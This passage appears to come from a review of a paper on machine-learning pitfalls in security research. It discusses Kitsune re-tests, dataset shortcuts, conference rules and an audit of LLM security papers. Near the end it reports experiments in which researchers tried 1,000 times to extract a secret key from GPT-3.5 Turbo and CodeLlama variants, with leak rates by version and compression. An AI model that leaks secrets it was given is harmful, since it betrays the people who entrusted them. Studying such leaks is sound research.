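An earlier study of Code Jam entries by Abuhamad's group had found that the passage of time made little difference. The templates therefore seem to be a fairly small part of the sampling bias in this field. The larger part comes from using competition entries at all, which deleting unused code doesn't fix.

### Detecting network intrusions

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) presents an intrusion detector for routers and similar devices, which often lack the memory or processing power for ordinary neural networks. The system computes 115 features for each packet and feeds them to 12 small autoencoders, networks that learn to compress their input and rebuild it. Another autoencoder combines their output. After training on normal traffic, the system rebuilds normal packets well and unusual ones badly, so a large error is a sign of an attack.

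Arp and colleagues re-tested it on a recording that Mirsky and colleagues had published, in which the Mirai malware infects a network of three PCs and nine smart devices. As a baseline they used a textbook rule for spotting outliers. The rule only counts the packets in each ten-second window. From a clean stretch of traffic it takes the lower and upper quartiles of that count, *Q*₁ and *Q*₃, and treats as normal any count between

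*Q*₁ − 1.5(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) and *Q*₃ + 1.5(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁).

Everything outside this range counts as an attack.

| Detector | Area under ROC curve | Recall at a false positive rate of 0.001 | Recall with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The rule does so well because the attack is easy to spot in this recording. Traffic changes sharply when the attack starts, after 74 minutes, and all normal activity seems to stop then, even though a dozen devices are on the network. Arp and colleagues suspect that the recording may combine separate captures. They also caution that packet counting would not necessarily catch Mirai in a real network, where an attack would be a tiny part of the traffic, and that Kitsune may well detect other attacks. They claim only that results on this recording cannot justify Kitsune's complexity,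 and that a simple baseline would have revealed this at once.

The weakness extends to much of the field's data. According to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), single-rule models do well on most security datasets because individual features correlate so strongly with the labels. *A Comparison of Neural Network-Based Intrusion Detection Against Signature-Based Detection*, a 2024 preprint, compares a replicated neural intrusion detector with a minimal system that matches traffic against known attack patterns. The pattern matcher did better even when the traffic changed only slightly.

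Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, looked for shortcuts in a new dataset of 3.6 million network connections. Its creators recorded each type of attack in its own time window. Excluding one type of attack that impersonates other devices, 99.5% of the attack traffic came from a single machine. Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on features of the traffic's behaviour, such as volume and timing, and then added the date and time of each connection. They averaged the F1 scores of the two classes to score each model.

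| Model | Behaviour only | Behaviour and timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 92.6% | 97.4% |
| Neural network | 92.6% | 84.1% |
| Linear model | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Decision trees can isolate the hours when an attack took place, which a linear model can't do. The averages are not very precise, because they come from only three splits of the data and most vary by about eight points between splits. The results for device impersonation are clearer. LightGBM detected 36% of this traffic from its behaviour and 99.5% once timestamps were added, with hardly any variation. That gain would vanish in a live network, because there is no reason to expect future attacks to fall within the same dates.

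The same study shows that an available shortcut does not always affect results much. Removing the device addresses changed LightGBM's score by only 0.3 points, even though the attacks were concentrated on one machine. But recall for DNS beaconing, in which an infected device hides messages to its controller in ordinary address lookups, fell from 27.8% to zero in three of the models. Roy and Minu attribute this to the loss of the attacker's address, but the comparison also removed port numbers and protocol details, so the address may not be the only cause.

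Data leakage also had a mixed effect, which depended on the metric. When Roy and Minu split connections at random, so that the training and test sets shared recording sessions, LightGBM's recall was up to 14 points higher than with a split by session. The average F1 score did not rise, and on behaviour features it fell from 92.6% to 88.7% because false alarms increased.

*Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes similar shortcuts in the related task of classifying encrypted traffic. In some datasets, the timestamps inside network packets can identify a mobile app, but this fails when a device randomises or disables them.

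### How far the four cases generalise

Arp and colleagues picked the four cases from fields in which they had published, and they acknowledge that this biases the selection. They defend the choice on the ground that they wanted to show that pitfalls can affect results. Four examples are enough for that, but not to estimate how much pitfalls change the results of a typical paper, because researchers looking for a demonstration will naturally choose systems and datasets in which they expect to find a problem. In the later studies, other teams found shortcuts in the same fields with different data, so the four cases are unlikely to be exceptions. But those teams were also looking for shortcuts, so their results don't give a typical effect size either.

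The people who built the re-tested systems have added little to the public debate, apart from those DREBIN researchers who were also on the team that re-tested it. Mirsky and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply about Kitsune. The team's review of 30 papers included those on DREBIN, VulDeePecker, Kitsune and the two authorship methods, so their authors may have answered its survey, but the answers are anonymous and concern the pitfalls in general.

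The experiments also cover only six of the ten pitfalls, and the choice doesn't match how common they are. Spurious correlations play a part in all four cases, although the reviewers found them in only 23% of the papers. Data snooping, which they found in 73%, has no experiment of its own. *TESSERACT* partly fills that gap, since the scores it reports fell by a third or more when the training data predated the test data. Inappropriate threat models appear in two thirds of the papers, but the four cases include no estimate of how much an attacker who targets the model would lower the published results.

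## What has the paper changed in research and reviewing?

The paper quickly won recognition, and other researchers have built on it. But there is little evidence that it has changed the rules of the leading conferences or made the pitfalls less common.

### Recognition

Three months after the paper won its Distinguished Paper Award, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, to which Arp and Rieck belong, publicised the award in *Cybersecurity under scrutiny* (2022) and said it hoped the work would raise awareness. In the magazine version of September 2023, Arp and colleagues wrote that they wanted this awareness to make the pitfalls less common. The paper can fairly be judged by whether that has happened, which an award can't show.

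In November 2024, *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the largest association of computer scientists, reprinted a shortened version of the paper as a "research highlight". It keeps the ten pitfalls but leaves out the advice on avoiding each one, for which Arp and colleagues refer readers to the original. The other magazine version does much the same, so people who know the work only from the short versions have learned much more about the pitfalls than about how to avoid them.

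Battista Biggio, a professor at the University of Cagliari and co-founder of a security company, wrote the commentary printed with the paper, *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* (2024). He sees the paper as a successor to Sommer and Paxson's 2010 critique of intrusion detection. He thinks the field's main difficulty is that its data goes out of date quickly. He also wants more tools and libraries that automate the design, debugging and continuous deployment of models, which he expects to help researchers overcome the pitfalls.

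Such tools would probably help with some pitfalls much more than others. A library can split data by date or prevent tuning on the test set, but it can't check whether the apps in a dataset resemble those people install, so it would miss this kind of sampling bias, which was the most common pitfall.

### Conference rules

The USENIX Security 2026 call for papers has a section called "Submitting ML Work to USENIX Security", but it neither mentions the paper nor lists its pitfalls. Influence on reviewing should be easy to document in published submission rules like these. Most of the section is about scope and choice of topic. For example, a new way of detecting intrusions belongs under network security, not under the security of machine learning. For 2027, USENIX moved nearly the same text to a separate page.

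A request for a threat model is the closest match to the ten pitfalls. Authors should describe the attacker, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack is. This resembles the remedy for inappropriate threat models (P10), but it appears among advice for people who study the security of machine learning itself, while P10 is mainly a problem for people who use machine learning as a tool and forget that someone may attack it. The request may also cover this second group, because it is addressed to "all papers submitted".

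USENIX also excludes work that mainly makes models more robust to noise or "spurious artifacts" without a deliberate adversary. A paper on a general fix for spurious correlations (P4) might therefore have to be published elsewhere. USENIX still welcomes critical evaluations, and its examples of accepted papers include one on the limits of machine learning for finding vulnerabilities.

The other three leading conferences don't name the paper in their calls for papers either (ACM CCS 2026, IEEE S&P 2027 and NDSS 2027).

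| Call | Guidance on machine-learning papers | Code and data |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Scope, topic and threat model | Due within three days of submission, or an explanation |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Scope, topic, threat model, and an evaluation linked to it | Due within three days of submission, or an explanation |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | No rule on evaluation; authors must disclose and justify any use of generative AI | Strongly encouraged at submission |
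| NDSS 2027 | No rule on evaluation | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |

ACM CCS comes closest to a rule on method. Its organisers treat approaches "lacking methodical rigor" as out of scope, but this guidance, too, is for papers on the security of machine learning.

Some general rules have become stricter. For 2026, USENIX began requiring authors to share their artifacts (code, data and similar material) at submission or explain why they can't, and reviewers use them to judge the paper. USENIX's preliminary call for 2027 adds "scientific rigor" to the criteria of originality, relevance, correctness and clarity. It also ends replication paper submissions, which USENIX had invited a year earlier to "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results".

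These changes have opposing effects. Access to code would help reviewers spot biased parameter selection (P5), which they often can't detect from the paper alone. But if data leaked from the test set into training, rerunning the code reproduces the inflated score. Someone has to question the experiment itself, and a replication paper was an obvious place to do that. Researchers can still submit such work as an ordinary paper or as a systematization of knowledge, a category for critical analyses of a whole area.

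The paper's influence on these changes is not documented. They came after it and partly fit its advice, but they have other plausible causes. USENIX presents its artifact rule as a way to make findings easier to reproduce, and poor reproducibility was a well-known problem in the field. Olszewski and colleagues had found artifacts for only 298 of 744 machine-learning papers, and only 20% of the repositories they tested gave the published results. The IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026 requires authors to explain how they dealt with the limitations of any language model they used, such as results that are hard to reproduce with a closed model. Its organisers credit this policy to IEEE SaTML, a smaller conference on trustworthy machine learning.

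The paper may still have influenced individual reviewers. Pierazzi and Wressnegger, who co-wrote it, sit on the large IEEE S&P committee for 2027, and any reviewer can apply its list of pitfalls even if no rule requires it. Most reviews are confidential, but IEEE S&P publishes a short meta-review with each accepted paper, giving the reasons for acceptance and any remaining concerns. Counting how often these concerns match one of the ten pitfalls would test the paper's influence more directly than reading calls for papers.

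### Automated checks

"Dos and Don'ts" has been used as training data for software. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for the volunteers who check a paper's code and data. One part searches the text of the paper they are checking for the ten pitfalls.

For each pitfall, the researchers write one prompt describing a paper that has it and another describing a paper that doesn't. A small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, processes a set of training papers under both prompts. The researchers compare the model's internal states under the two prompts and extract the main direction in which they differ, *d*. A new paper produces an internal state *v*, and its score for the pitfall is the extent to which *v* points along *d*:

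*s* = *v* · *d* / ‖*d*‖.

A conventional classifier then turns the scores into verdicts. Heye and colleagues trained it on ten of the 30 papers that Arp and colleagues had graded and tested it on the other 20. It was 90% to 100% accurate on seven pitfalls, with F1 scores from 0.92 to 1. It did little better than guessing on biased parameter selection (P5), as might be expected given that the human reviewers had marked most papers as unclear on that pitfall.

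The software has not been tested on the two most common pitfalls, sampling bias (P1) and data snooping (P3). The method needs at least five papers with a pitfall and five without it, and too few of the 30 papers were free of these two.

The results for the other seven are promising but imprecise. With 20 test papers, 90% accuracy means two mistakes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The classifier also learned to reproduce the grades of one team of reviewers, so it would repeat any errors they made. Heye and colleagues call for a test on a larger dataset.

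Another of their headline results uses an inappropriate performance measure (P7). Two other parts of the toolkit together predict whether a paper's code will run, with an accuracy of 72%. But 74% of the papers in that test had code that did not run, so a program that always answered "no" would have been 74% accurate. The toolkit is more useful than this comparison suggests, because it also prepared a working environment for about 28% of the papers whose code does run.

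Confidentiality rules limit how conferences could use such tools. ACM CCS forbids reviewers from giving any part of a submission to an outside AI service. The pitfall checker runs on a local machine and would comply with this rule, but the part that sets up code sends material to OpenAI.

### An audit of language-model research

The most direct successor to the 2022 review is *Chasing Shadows* (December 2025), in which Evertz, Risse and colleagues looked for nine pitfalls in security research that uses or studies large language models. Three of its fifteen authors, Arp, Quiring and Wressnegger, also co-wrote the 2022 review, which identified ten pitfalls.

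They searched the four leading security conferences and four software engineering conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024. A keyword search gave more than 1,000 candidates. They read the abstracts, and the full texts where necessary, and kept the 72 papers in which a language model was essential to a security contribution. Two reviewers graded each paper independently and then discussed their differences. They passed 25 of the 648 grades to a larger group.

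The grades resemble those of 2022, with the addition of *likely present*. Reviewers could give this grade when they had no explicit evidence of a pitfall but thought it highly plausible, for example when a test dataset had been online before the model's training data was collected.

| Pitfall | Papers affected (of 72) | Without *likely present* | Discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity: the exact version is unclear | 62 | 62 | 0 |
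| Data leakage: the model may have trained on test data | 47 | 20 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy: conclusions extend to untested models | 34 | 33 | 5 |
| Context truncation: inputs are too long for the model | 24 | 18 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity: results depend on one fixed or poor prompt | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| Spurious correlations | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| Data poisoning: nobody checked training data from the web | 20 | 3 | 0 |
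| Inaccurate labels: a language model assigned them unchecked | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Model collapse: the model trained on other models' output | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall that was at least partly present, and the researchers had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found. Model ambiguity was fully present in 53 papers (73.6%) and partly present in nine more, which largely explains why no paper was free of pitfalls. It is also among the easiest to fix, since authors only need to state the exact model version and when they used it.

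The reviewers agreed less than those of 2022, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 compared with 0.832 on a similar measure, alpha. Evertz and colleagues call this agreement solid, though it is moderate by a common rule of thumb. Kappa can be low even when reviewers mostly agree, if one grade is much more common than the others. Some caution about the exact counts is still warranted, especially where they depend on *likely present* grades.

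Evertz and colleagues also ran experiments to measure how leakage affects results. They trained a code model, CodeT5+, to find vulnerabilities in three standard datasets and added growing portions of the test set to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they leaked more.

Evertz and colleagues then looked for real leakage in seven existing models. They gave each model the first half of 100 descriptions of code changes from one of the datasets, PrimeVul, and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as success, and the models also failed the same test with program functions. Evertz and colleagues conclude that leakage is unlikely in this case. The test doesn't rule it out, because a model can benefit from data it can't reproduce. But PrimeVul draws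 on well-known public projects, which would make a reviewer suspect leakage, so the result is a reason to doubt some of the 27 *likely present* grades for this pitfall.

For model ambiguity, they repeated a published method for detecting hateful posts. The original paper identified the model only as "GPT-4", so they tried three versions of it. The counts in the last two columns are based on a test set of 416 posts, 156 of them hateful, which fits the percentages they report.

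| Version | Precision | Recall | Hateful posts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 87% | 82% | 128 | 19 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 96% | 41% | 64 | 3 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 88% | 62% | 96 | 13 |

The first version detected twice as many hateful posts as the second. The later versions seem to use a narrower definition of hate speech and may classify an insult as toxic rather than hateful. Evertz and colleagues say that a better prompt could probably correct this.

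The three versions are closer to separate models than to snapshots of one. In another experiment in the same paper, Evertz and colleagues list the second version under GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4.1 is a later model. The comparison is still relevant to anyone trying to reproduce a paper that says only "GPT-4", but it overstates how much a single model changes between updates. The other experiment, in which the researchers gave models a secret key and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, is a cleaner test. The key leaked in 4.6% of attempts on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and in 16.1% on the next.

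Open models vary too, because people distribute them in compressed forms that store each number with fewer bits. The small model CodeLlama revealed the key in about 18% of attempts when uncompressed and about 70% when compressed to two bits. Two distributors' four-bit versions revealed it in 15% and 58% of attempts.

The evidence on context truncation is less direct, since Evertz and colleagues did not measure how many vulnerabilities the models missed because of it. About half of the vulnerable functions in the three datasets are longer than 512 tokens, and eight of the 15 papers on finding vulnerabilities used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer.

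### Has practice improved?

Comparing the two audits doesn't show what the paper has changed, because they covered different problems in different kinds of papers. Of the problems in the newer audit, only data leakage, spurious correlations and inaccurate labels closely match any of the ten pitfalls from 2022, and the newer definition of inaccurate labels covers only labels assigned by a language model. Model ambiguity, the most common problem in the newer papers, wasn't on the 2022 list.

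The 2022 team hand-picked its papers, while Evertz and colleagues took every language-model paper that met their criteria. They also added software engineering conferences and included research on attacks against the models.

Even for the shared pitfalls, a comparison could easily mislead. In 2022, reviewers found data snooping in 73% of the papers. In the newer sample, 65% of papers have data leakage if *likely present* counts and 28% if it doesn't, which could suggest either a small improvement or a large one. Spurious correlations affected 23% of the older papers and either 31% or 7% of the newer ones, depending on the same choice, which would be a rise or a fall.

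The share of pitfalls that researchers discussed fell from 22% to 15.7%, almost entirely because nobody discussed model ambiguity. Without that pitfall, the share in the newer papers is about 21%, so the drop is weak evidence of a general decline in awareness.

There is less evidence outside language models. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes three careful comparisons of intrusion detection algorithms that each rank a different type of model first. It attributes the conflict to differences in evaluation design, which can change the scores by more than the gaps between the algorithms. Arp and colleagues warned about this kind of problem, but three comparisons can't show whether it is becoming less common.
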